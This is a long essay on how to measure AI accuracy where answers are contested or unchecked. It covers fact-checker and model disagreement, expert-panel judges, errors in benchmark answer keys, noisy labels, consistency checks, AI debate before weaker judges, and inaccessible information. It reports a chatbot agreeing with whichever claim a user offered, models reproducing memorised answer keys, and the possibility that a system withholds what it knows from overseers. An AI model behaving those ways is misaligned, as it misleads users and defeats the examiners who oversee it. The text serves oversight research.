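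Whether the United States was a democracy in 1900 depends on how democracy is defined. William McKinley and William Jennings Bryan fought a competitive election that year, and the losing side accepted the result. But women could vote for president in only four states, and southern states were preventing most Black men from voting. Polity, a dataset that political scientists often use, gives the United States of 1900 its top score because it measures how leaders gain power and what limits them, not who can vote. Someone who thinks democracy requires nearly all adults to have a vote would say the country was not a democracy.

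A superhuman system could estimate more accurately than historians how many people the southern laws kept from voting, and it could apply any stated definition of democracy without mistakes. If Gallie is right, it could not find a general principle that shows which definition is correct, though its arguments might still give someone good reason to change sides. A critic could reply that we should replace "democracy" with two new words, one for competition and one for inclusion, and that each resulting claim would then be true or false. This would help researchers but would probably not end the public dispute, because both sides want the approval that the old word carries.

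Finally, people may agree on the facts and on what the words mean but differ in their values. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two suitable patients. Doctors expect the kidney to give a 30-year-old 15 more years of life and a 60-year-old eight more, but the older patient has waited four years longer. Someone who wants to save the most years of life would choose the younger patient, while someone who thinks whoever has waited longest should go first would choose the older one.

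An AI system could predict kidney patients' survival better than doctors do. Whether it could also be more accurate about who should get a donated kidney depends on whether that question has a true answer, and philosophers disagree about this. If it has one, a more capable system might find it, but nobody knows how to check the system's answer. If it doesn't, the system could still work out what each principle for allocating kidneys implies, and identify when someone's choices contradict the principle they claim to follow.

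Real disputes usually have more than one of these sources. Whether Johnson's case set a precedent depends partly on how often later members of Congress appealed to it. A system that had read every speech could establish that better than any historian. The answer also depends on what "precedent" means for a body that can ignore its own past decisions. Beliefs about when Congress ought to remove a president may influence both judgements.

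### Recognizing what can be checked

To break a dispute down in this way, a system has to recognize which parts a fixed procedure could settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) tested a version of this task that sounds easy. Rhodes split regulations into single conditions and asked language models whether a fixed check could settle each one or whether it needed judgement. For example, checking "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" only requires comparing dates, while deciding whether "The disclosure is adequate" requires judgement.

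The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, but three models disagreed on 54% of 175 conditions from the European Union's AI Act. With a fourth model, the figure was 65%. Adding a model cannot lower this figure, because any existing disagreement remains. The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, in versions that are now old.

When Rhodes put neutral wrapping around disputed legal conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus reversed its answer for 33% of them, compared with 5% of the conditions on which the models had all agreed. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. The models may disagree because many legal conditions are borderline, but a model that was tracking a real boundary should at least give consistent answers when the meaning stays the same.

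Stricter instructions with worked examples reduced the models' disagreement on the AI Act from 65% to 34%. Across the AI Act and a set of financial rules, the instructions led the models to agree on 71 conditions where they had previously disagreed, but the agreed answer was right for only 58% of them. Always answering "a fixed check can settle it" would have been right for 75%. Where the models had agreed without the extra instructions, they were right 89% of the time. These accuracy figures are less reliable than the disagreement rates because they depend on an answer key written by a language model. Still, they suggest that people can make models agree without making them more accurate.

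### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers make judgements of this kind every day. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers often treat questions open to honest disagreement, such as predictions and claims about causes, as if they had plain answers. They also objected that fact-checkers sometimes split one statement into several claims, or merge several claims into one verdict, without a clear rule.

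Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had generalized from anecdotes and included organizations that did not check facts regularly. She also presented evidence that the main American fact-checkers were highly consistent when they examined the same claims. Uscinski answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, so their consistency doesn't establish accuracy.

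Chloe Lim found much less agreement in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), which compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had received a verdict from both. On those, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The fact-checkers agreed well on plain truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

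The difference between these results may come largely from the rating scales. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared verdicts on 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After allowing for small differences between the two scales, they found only one pair of verdicts that conflicted. Fact-checkers seem to agree fairly well on whether a claim is broadly right, but poorly on whether to call it "half true" or "mostly false".

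Comparisons with fact-checkers are a limited test of AI. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's verdicts, on a six-step scale, for more than 6,000 claims. The models scored poorly on their own. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that models mainly lack the right information. But the summaries came from PolitiFact, which had already judged the claims. A fact-checker from another organization, working without those summaries, might also have scored well below 0.90.

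### How far models agree

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), a May study from the fact-checking company Lenz, compared five leading AI systems' verdicts on 1,000 claims submitted by the company's users. Each system had to answer "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", with no explanation. The systems did not all give the same answer on 67% of the claims. On 21%, at least one system answered "True" and another "False".

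Jordanov argued that only one of the four verdicts can be correct, so at least one system must have been wrong whenever the systems disagreed. Critics disputed this after kostaj (2026) posted the study on Hacker News as *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. They pointed out that a statement can be both true and misleading, and that the instructions did not define the verdicts. For example, the systems split between "True" and "Mostly True" on a claim about common reasons for rejected Egyptian visa applications, and either verdict seemed reasonable.

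The critics also objected that the systems could not answer "I don't know". Three of the five could not search the web, so they could only guess whether Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026, which was one of the claims. The poster, kostaj, replied that an early version had let models abstain, but that some seemed to do so to avoid hard questions.

In August Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a new version of *Beyond Benchmarks* that met several of these objections.

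| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible verdicts | Four, undefined | Five, each with a short definition |
| Systems with web search | Two of five | Five of five |
| Reasoning before the verdict | No | Yes |
| Claims without a unanimous verdict | 67% | 63% |
| Claims with both "True" and "False" verdicts | 21% | 3% |

The overall rate of disagreement hardly changed, but flat contradictions almost disappeared. The researchers also used newer models and different claims, so the table can't show how much of the fall came from better instructions. It does suggest that the May figure of 21% is a poor guide to systems that can search and explain themselves. The remaining disagreement resembles that among fact-checkers. The systems were unanimous about half the time when most of them chose "True" or "False", but only about 5% to 11% of the time when most chose a verdict in between.

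The systems usually reported high confidence, rating 76% of their answers 9 or 10 out of 10. They had to choose a verdict every time, so this rating was their only way to express uncertainty.

### Forum AI and the judgement of experts

Forum AI, whose test of news answers came up earlier, tries to measure performance on contested questions by copying expert judgement. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* reports that Brown and Robbie Goldfarb, both former Meta executives, started the company with $3 million in funding. Its geopolitics experts include the historian Niall Ferguson, the former secretary of state Antony Blinken and the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the method:

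1. The company collects questions that people ask about politics and the news.
2. Experts explain at length what a good answer would contain, and staff turn this into written criteria.
3. The experts apply the criteria to real answers from AI systems. Where they disagree, the company revises the criteria.
4. Staff give language models the experts' criteria, verdicts and reasoning, and adjust these AI judges until their verdicts match the experts'.

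*Who decides what AI tells you*, a May 2026 article, reports Brown's statement that the AI judges reach roughly 90% consensus with the experts. Forum AI gives a figure of 86% in its own account of the news test. Both figures measure how closely the judges match the panel, not how often the panel is right.

The best-known result from the test concerns the US midterm elections. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers to questions about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. At least 54% of the answers (90% minus 36%) failed only because of a political lean or an unsuitable source, so the 90% figure isn't a rate of factual error. An answer can cite a Chinese state newspaper on the American system of government, as one of Claude's did, and still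 be entirely true.

Readers can accept the 36% figure with less trust in the panel than the 90% figure requires, because they can check many of the errors against records. For example, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. But readers have to rely on the experts, and on the judges that imitate them, to determine whether an answer leans to the left.

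The AI judges make mistakes too, and their 86% agreement with the experts is not enough to work out how many of the 36% they flagged wrongly. If they wrongly flagged 14% of error-free answers, every chatbot in the test would have a measured error rate of at least about 14%. ChatGPT's was about 9% across all subjects, so the judges must wrongly flag less than 14% of error-free answers, at least for ChatGPT. The published figures do not show how often the judges miss errors.

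### Does agreement with experts measure truth?

Agreement with experts is good evidence when the experts have a record of being right and would not all make the same mistake. If Blinken and McCarthy, from opposing parties, agree on what a treaty requires, that is stronger evidence than agreement between two allies. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* goes further, saying that its experts reason better than current AI systems about complex political issues. It gives arguments for this, such as the experts' experience in judging sources, but no test on questions whose answers later became known.

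When experts disagree, an average of their views may be no closer to the truth. Suppose one expert thinks new sanctions have a 10% chance of changing a government's policy and another thinks 90%. The average is 50%, which neither expert believes and the evidence may not support. Forum AI acknowledges that its judges are meant to capture "the central tendency of expert judgment" and cannot remove real disagreement.

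A system can also be right for reasons that the experts did not give. Ghafoor and colleagues compared the models' explanations with those of expert reviewers who had examined the same 84 health claims. Only 19% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the experts'. The researchers then checked whether the rest were faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to show that it was false. Those that matched the experts' and those that passed this check together made up 82% of the total. This percentage may be too high, because three AI models, including GPT-5, did part of the checking. Even so, a test that counted only agreement with the experts would have rejected much apparently sound reasoning.

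Rhodes found the opposite problem, in which agreement made weak results look good. He had a program write automatic checks for conditions in the AI Act, and kept the checks that always matched a reference AI judge on a set of trial cases. A fixed check could actually settle 67% of the conditions whose checks passed, excluding those for which the judge always gave the same verdict. The figure was 62% before this selection, so the difference could easily be chance. The matching checks had copied the judge's verdicts, including its tendency to treat questions of judgement as if they were mechanical.

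### Reporting who holds what, and why

When nobody can check a contested claim itself, a system can often still report accurately who holds which view and why. There may be no agreed way to check whether Johnson's case set a precedent, but a reader can check which historians say it did, and which speeches they rely on, by looking up their books. For widely held views, examiners can use surveys or ask the holders whether they recognize the description. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding test of this kind, the "ideological Turing test", in which people try to state their opponents' position so well that observers cannot tell them from real supporters.

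Superhuman accuracy is quite possible in describing what political groups believe, because people often describe the views of those they disagree with poorly. A 2019 survey by the organization More in Common found that Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as actually did. A system with access to survey data on both parties could easily give more accurate estimates.

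Such a report should also stay the same when a user signals a preference. Forum AI gave four chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received, while Grok took the same side both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. As with Full Fact's repeated questions, an examiner can detect inconsistency like ChatGPT's without an answer key, but would miss a system that consistently misdescribed one side.

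The main objection is that this approach can create false balance. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined American newspaper articles about global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to it and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Each article may have described both views correctly, but giving them equal attention falsely suggested that scientists were evenly divided.

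A system can reduce this risk by stating how many relevant experts hold each view and how strong their evidence is. But someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice may also be contested. A report of expert opinion can also be accurate when the opinion is wrong. In 1980, for example, an accurate report of what most doctors believed about the cause of ulcers would have misled a patient who assumed the doctors were right.

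False balance is worse when people have already checked the claim in question. In polls about the 2020 US presidential election, roughly a third of Americans have said that Joe Biden did not win legitimately. But officials recounted votes in disputed states, courts heard dozens of lawsuits, and neither found enough fraud to have changed the result. A system that described only the two camps would report opinion accurately but leave out an answer it could give. Whether the voting rules that year were fair is a different question, and describing the competing views may be the most accurate answer to it.

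## Measuring a system that is more accurate than its examiners

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions is wrong on 50 of them. One system answers every question correctly. Another correctly answers 920 of the 950 questions the key has right, and repeats 40 of the key's 50 mistakes. Graded against the key, the first system scores 950 and the second scores 960, so the less accurate system ranks higher.

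| | Perfect system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions answered correctly | 950 | 920 |
| Mistakes in the key repeated | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 950 | 960 |
| Questions it really got right | 1,000 | 920 to 930 |

The less accurate system gets the higher score. In general, if the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, and a system is right on a share a of the sound ones and repeats a share m of the key's mistakes, then

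score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

With e at 5%, the second part can add at most five points. That is too little to explain a ten-point lead between two weak systems, but it can easily change the order of two systems that both score around 95%. A system may repeat the key's mistakes because it learned from the same textbooks as the examiners, or because the key was in its training text.

Researchers can estimate the score above which a system must be matching errors in the test's labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), for example, tests whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. It estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right, so a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86%, so label errors do not yet limit its score.

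### Errors in well-known keys

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, was for years among the most widely quoted tests of language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the whole test is flawed, based on a review by 14 experts of 100 questions from each subject. The flaws include unclear questions, questions with several right answers, and wrong entries in the answer key. One logic question treats "(F and L) and not C" as right and "F and L and not C" as wrong, though they mean the same thing.

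Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57% of the sampled questions. Ten leading models of the time scored 55% to 60% on the full set of virology questions, but 86% to 93% on the sound ones. GPT-4 was among the top scorers on the full set but came last on the sound questions. In law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the key.

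Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a newer and harder test of 2,500 questions written by specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, explains that a question could enter only if leading models failed it. But a model can fail because the question is hard or because the contributor's answer is wrong. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong answers, and models solve 90% of the sound ones but never reproduce the wrong answers, then 95 sound questions and all 50 bad ones pass the filter, which raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 34%. Human reviewers could have caught some wrong answers, but the organizers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

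Estimates of HLE's error rate depend on who checks it. The organizers' final audit covered 200 questions and found disagreement with the answer key on 15.4%. A review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a higher figure from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, which compared the answers with published literature. The organizers object that sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in print. Such answers may be right, but outsiders have no good way to check them.

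*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole test, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing the other 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. One question concerned a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model would accept a word if both were the same model. The original key gave a rate slightly below 1, because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware, and the revised key gives exactly 1.

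Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The revisers, who work for Alibaba, consulted AI models' answers while looking for errors and proposing fixes. This may have moved the new answer key toward answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions.

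The flaws also differed by subject. Of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had answers that were plainly wrong. Among the failed questions in physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers could not tell whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were correct. They had less suitable expertise in some of these fields, so better-qualified reviewers could settle some of those answers.

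### Examining the disagreements

The cheapest way to correct a key is to examine only the questions on which it disagrees with the system, as the SAFE researchers did with a sample of 100. This is enough to show which of the two is more accurate. When a question has one right answer and both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so

system's accuracy − key's accuracy = share of questions where only the system is right − share where only the key is right

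As with SAFE, though, the disagreements alone do not show how accurate the system or the key is. Suppose the second system in the example is right on 10 of the 40 questions where it disagrees with the key, and the key is right on the other 30. Once experts correct the key on those 10, the system's score rises from 960 to 970, although it is really right on only 930 questions, because it also makes 40 errors that match the key's and so go unexamined. The perfect system would score 960 on the corrected key and still come second, unless the experts also examined its disagreements.

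*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used a similar shortcut. It reviewed an answer in the key only if at most one model had given the same answer. This review found two errors in the key to a high-school exam, but it would have missed any error that two or more models had also made.

To find shared mistakes, examiners also have to check some of the agreements. In the example, the system and the original key agree on 960 questions and are both wrong on 40 of them. A random sample of 200 agreements would contain about eight shared mistakes, enough to show that the score was several points too high.

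To estimate a system's accuracy from a sample of its answers, examiners must choose the sample at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what checks prove from what they make likely. If examiners check 200 out of 1,000 answers and find 180 right, they have proved only that between 180 and 980 are right, because the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right. If they drew the 200 at random, they can estimate an accuracy of 90%, give or take about four points. Choi and colleagues simulated such checks on 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, of which 80.5% were right. When they sampled in proportion to the number of answers at each level of the model's confidence, estimates from 200 checks were typically within about 2.5 points of the true figure.

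Adjudicators also make mistakes. One person listened to 197 clips to estimate the quality of the labels in *TamilEOT* and misjudged three. All seven original labellers had disagreed with this person in the same direction on those three clips, and a second listening showed that the labellers were right.

### One imperfect label per answer

Many evaluations ask one person to mark each answer right or wrong. Most of the analysis by Choi and colleagues assumes that these marks are always correct, but an appendix to their October 2026 paper drops that assumption. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, s the chance that an examiner accepts a right answer, and α the chance that an examiner accepts a wrong one. The share of answers that examiners accept is then

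r = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

If examiners accept 90% of a system's answers, its accuracy could be any of these:

| Right answers that examiners accept | Wrong answers that examiners accept | System's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 20% | 93% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

In the first row, the system is perfect and every rejection is an examiner's mistake. In the last row, the examiners miss half of the system's errors. A million more labels of the same kind would make the 90% figure more precise but would not show which row is correct. It is generally impossible to determine the system's true accuracy from one noisy label per answer without any information about the examiners' reliability.

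If examiners know s and α, they can work backwards:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

Measuring these rates requires a set of answers whose correctness has been established by a more reliable method, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists. The set should resemble the answers being tested, because examiners who catch nearly all the errors in a beginner's algebra may miss most of the errors in a superhuman system's answers. A correction based on how well they checked the algebra would then be badly wrong for the system.

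Several labels for each answer can help measure accuracy even if nobody knows the truth. Suppose three labellers, one of which may be the AI system, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Assume that each is better than chance, is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, and errs independently of the others. Let c be twice a labeller's accuracy minus 1, so a labeller who is right 95% of the time has c = 0.9. For any two labellers, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their c values.

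Say that the system agrees with one examiner on 86% of questions and with another on 77%, while the examiners agree with each other on 74%. The products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The square of the system's c is therefore

0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

which makes c = 0.9 and the system's accuracy 95%. The same calculation gives the examiners 90% and 80%. Patterns of agreement can thus show that a system is more accurate than everyone who checked it.

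This estimate depends heavily on the examiners and the system making their mistakes independently. If the examiners had learned from the same textbook and their shared mistakes raised their agreement from 74% to 80%, the same formula would give an accuracy of about 90% for the system. If the system shared mistakes with the examiners, the estimate could be too high. AI systems often share mistakes with each other, so adding more of them to the panel can make the problem worse.

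*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's more general 1979 version of this approach on simulated labellers, with three, five or seven labels per item. Estimating each labeller's pattern of mistakes recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. But the simulated labellers made their mistakes independently of one another, and real labellers may not.

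Examiners who use an AI judge to mark answers still need reliable human labels to measure the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model and a judge on one multiple-choice test, and found only six in which measuring those error rates would have taken fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything from an accurate model, but its verdicts are then of little use for estimating how many errors the model makes.

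### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Some questions span so many fields that no single specialist can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure accuracy using judgements that rule out an answer, called complementary labels.

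Each question has K options, one of them right, and each option has a specialist. For every question, the examiners pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the right one. A yes gives the examiners the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong option. They then measure how often the system chose an option that a specialist ruled out, and call this share q.

Let A be the system's accuracy on these questions. A right answer never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and if the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, it matches the system's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

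q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and so

A = 1 − (K − 1) × q

Examiners can estimate a system's accuracy without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. If each question has four options and the examiners can rule out one, a system that chooses the ruled-out option 3% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.03, or 91%.

Each wrong option must be equally likely to be ruled out, so the examiners choose the specialist at random. If specialists could pick which option to reject, they would tend to choose the most obviously wrong one, which the system would rarely have chosen. If a system is wrong 9% of the time but its wrong answer matches the rejected option in only one in ten of those cases, instead of one in three, then q is 0.9% and the formula gives an accuracy of 97.3% instead of the true 91%.

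The specialists' mistakes also have a large effect on the estimate. If 1% of their rejections rule out the right answer, a perfect system will have q = 1% and an estimated accuracy of only 97%.

The method also requires more labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, Yin and colleagues calculate that examiners need

(1 + (K − 2) / A) × n

complementary ones. For four options and an accuracy of 91%, that is about 3.2 times as many, and for ten options nearly ten times. This may still be worthwhile when ordinary labels are unobtainable. But the approach works only for questions with a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right, and "Did Johnson's case set a precedent?" does not become such a question when someone adds four boxes to tick.

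### Consistency checks

As with Full Fact's repeated questions, inconsistent answers can reveal errors without an answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general rule. Find questions x₁, x₂ and so on whose true answers must stand in some relation, whatever those answers are. If P is the relation between the questions, Q the relation that must hold between the answers, and f(x) the system's answer to x, then a consistent system satisfies

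P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a team can win the football World Cup only if it survives the group stage. If a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts would have to be wrong, though the check would not show which one.

Chess is a good test because programs play far better than people, yet a beginner can see that certain positions must be equally good. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source program. On 400,000 positions from a database of games, they checked whether its evaluation stayed the same after a player made the only legal move, after a player made the program's recommended move, and when the two sides swapped places. They also generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or reflecting these positions does not change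 who should win, because the board's direction matters only for pawns and castling.

The program was usually consistent, but one rotation changed its estimate of White's winning chance from 1% to 71%, so at least one of those estimates was badly wrong. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate. Of the 200,000 boards without pawns, about 160 had evaluations that differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

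Fluri and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for board positions that produced inconsistent evaluations. With the tested program at the strongest setting they tried, the search found up to 40 times as many failures as random sampling. A system that rarely fails on ordinary questions may therefore fail much more often when an opponent chooses the questions.

Small inconsistencies in forecasts are common and mostly harmless, so examiners need to measure their size. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) uses the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose exactly one of two rivals will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. If the forecaster will buy tickets for 60 cents that pay $1 if the named rival wins, a gambler can sell it one ticket on each rival for a total of $1.20. Only one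 ticket will pay out, so the gambler keeps 20 cents whoever wins.

The measure itself assumes a market that changes its price as people bet. A gambler who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if it happens, and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. In this case, the best strategy is to move both rivals from 60% to 50%. Whoever wins, the gambler receives

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 ≈ 0.041

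Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster would score roughly 0.01 by giving two rival outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then a recent reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its opposite.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The overall correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the inconsistency measure and the set of questions. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and some individual checks had no useful relation to accuracy. The researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent. This improved results on the checks they had adjusted for, but not reliably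 on other checks or in accuracy. Developers who train a system to pass consistency checks may therefore make those checks unreliable as a test of its accuracy.

Consistency checks can expose errors, but passing them doesn't prove that an answer is true. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will give probabilities for an event and its opposite that add up to 100%, and will give the same answer however the question is worded. A system that dates Johnson's impeachment to 1870, and shifts everything else in his presidency by two years to match, could also pass any number of checks. Someone would have to check an outside record to find the error.

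### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a person who knows less than either of them. The proposal builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Long addition shows how this could work. One debater claims that a million numbers have a certain total, and the other denies it. The judge has time to look up only one number:

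1. The first debater states a subtotal for each half of the list. The two must add up to the claimed total.
2. The second debater chooses the half whose subtotal it says is wrong.
3. They divide that half in the same way and continue until one number is left, which takes at most 20 rounds.
4. The judge looks up that number.

If the original total was false, at least one subtotal is false at every stage, and an honest opponent can always choose it. If the total was true, the first debater can give true subtotals throughout, and a dishonest opponent ends up disputing a correct number. In both cases, the judge reaches the right verdict after checking only one number out of a million.

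Experiments in 2024 gave debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

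A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on more kinds of questions the same year, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. But when the judge had the same information and was less able, as in mathematics and programming, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This is a serious limitation, because a superhuman system's advantage over its examiners may come from better reasoning rather than extra information.

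Results from 2025 were also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19. People were about ten percentage points more accurate with two opposing AI advisers than with one, and those who already held mainstream views gained considerably more than sceptics. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in several games. The success rate was much higher for debate than for the other games, but it was only about 52% when the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one used in chess.

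Debate can also fail if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw. In the addition example, the second debater has to know which half contains the error. A dishonest debater could offer an argument with so many interlocking steps that neither side can find the mistake. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by having one debater break a claim into smaller ones and the other assign probabilities to them. They proved that an honest debater can succeed without vastly more computing power than its opponent, but only for arguments whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

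The judge's verdict is still an imperfect label. Khan and colleagues already knew the correct answers, so they could calculate that judges were right 88% of the time. That rate may not hold for questions whose answers nobody knows. The debaters may also share a false belief, especially if they are copies of the same model. The debater assigned the correct answer may then not know the best evidence for it, and the judge may never hear that evidence.

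## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to the rest

Nearly every accuracy figure for an AI system comes from questions that somebody could check. People who trust the system on other questions too are usually relying on an inference:

1. The system is right about nearly all the questions that people can check.
2. The abilities behind those answers also produce its answers to questions that people cannot check.
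3. Those abilities work about as well where people cannot check as where they can.
4. The system reports what it has worked out even when nobody can check the report.
5. Therefore, most of its answers to questions that people cannot check are right.

People reason the same way about human experts. Someone whose mechanic was right about the brakes and the battery will probably believe the mechanic about the gearbox.

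Random sampling cannot replace this inference, because examiners can sample only questions they can check. If people can check 600 of a system's 1,000 answers and find 588 of them right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 58.8% to 98.8%. Only an argument about how the system produces its answers can narrow that range.

### Uneven abilities

The premise that a system is right wherever people can check is close to true in many subjects, but high averages can hide surprising gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

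The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so reliably. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once, so these models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. But leading models have contributed to proofs about famous problems in mathematics. We can safely assume that a person who can do that can count mugs, but the same assumption is much less safe for a model. A high score on one kind of question is therefore limited evidence about accuracy on another.

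Accuracy may also be lower on questions people cannot check. Developers can train a system most effectively on tasks with fast, reliable checks, as Wei's "verifier's law" implies, so a system has usually had its best training on checkable questions. It may also use different abilities on the rest. A system can multiply two large numbers by running a program, but it has to weigh what people have written to explain the cause of a war, so perfect multiplication is very little evidence of how well it judges historical causes.

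### Inaccessible information

Even a system with the right abilities might not report what it has worked out. In 2020 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, described how a system could contain information that its trainers have no way to obtain. Christiano called information accessible if trainers can reach it in either of two ways:

- **Direct checking:** They can check it themselves, with the help of other accessible information. For this purpose, it is enough if they can check it even once during training.
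- **Transfer:** The simplest model that gives them some accessible information also gives them this information.

Information that trainers cannot reach by any combination of these is inaccessible. Christiano illustrated the difference with pairs of questions:

| Probably accessible | Possibly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my bank statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
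| Am I coughing? | What is my immune system doing? |
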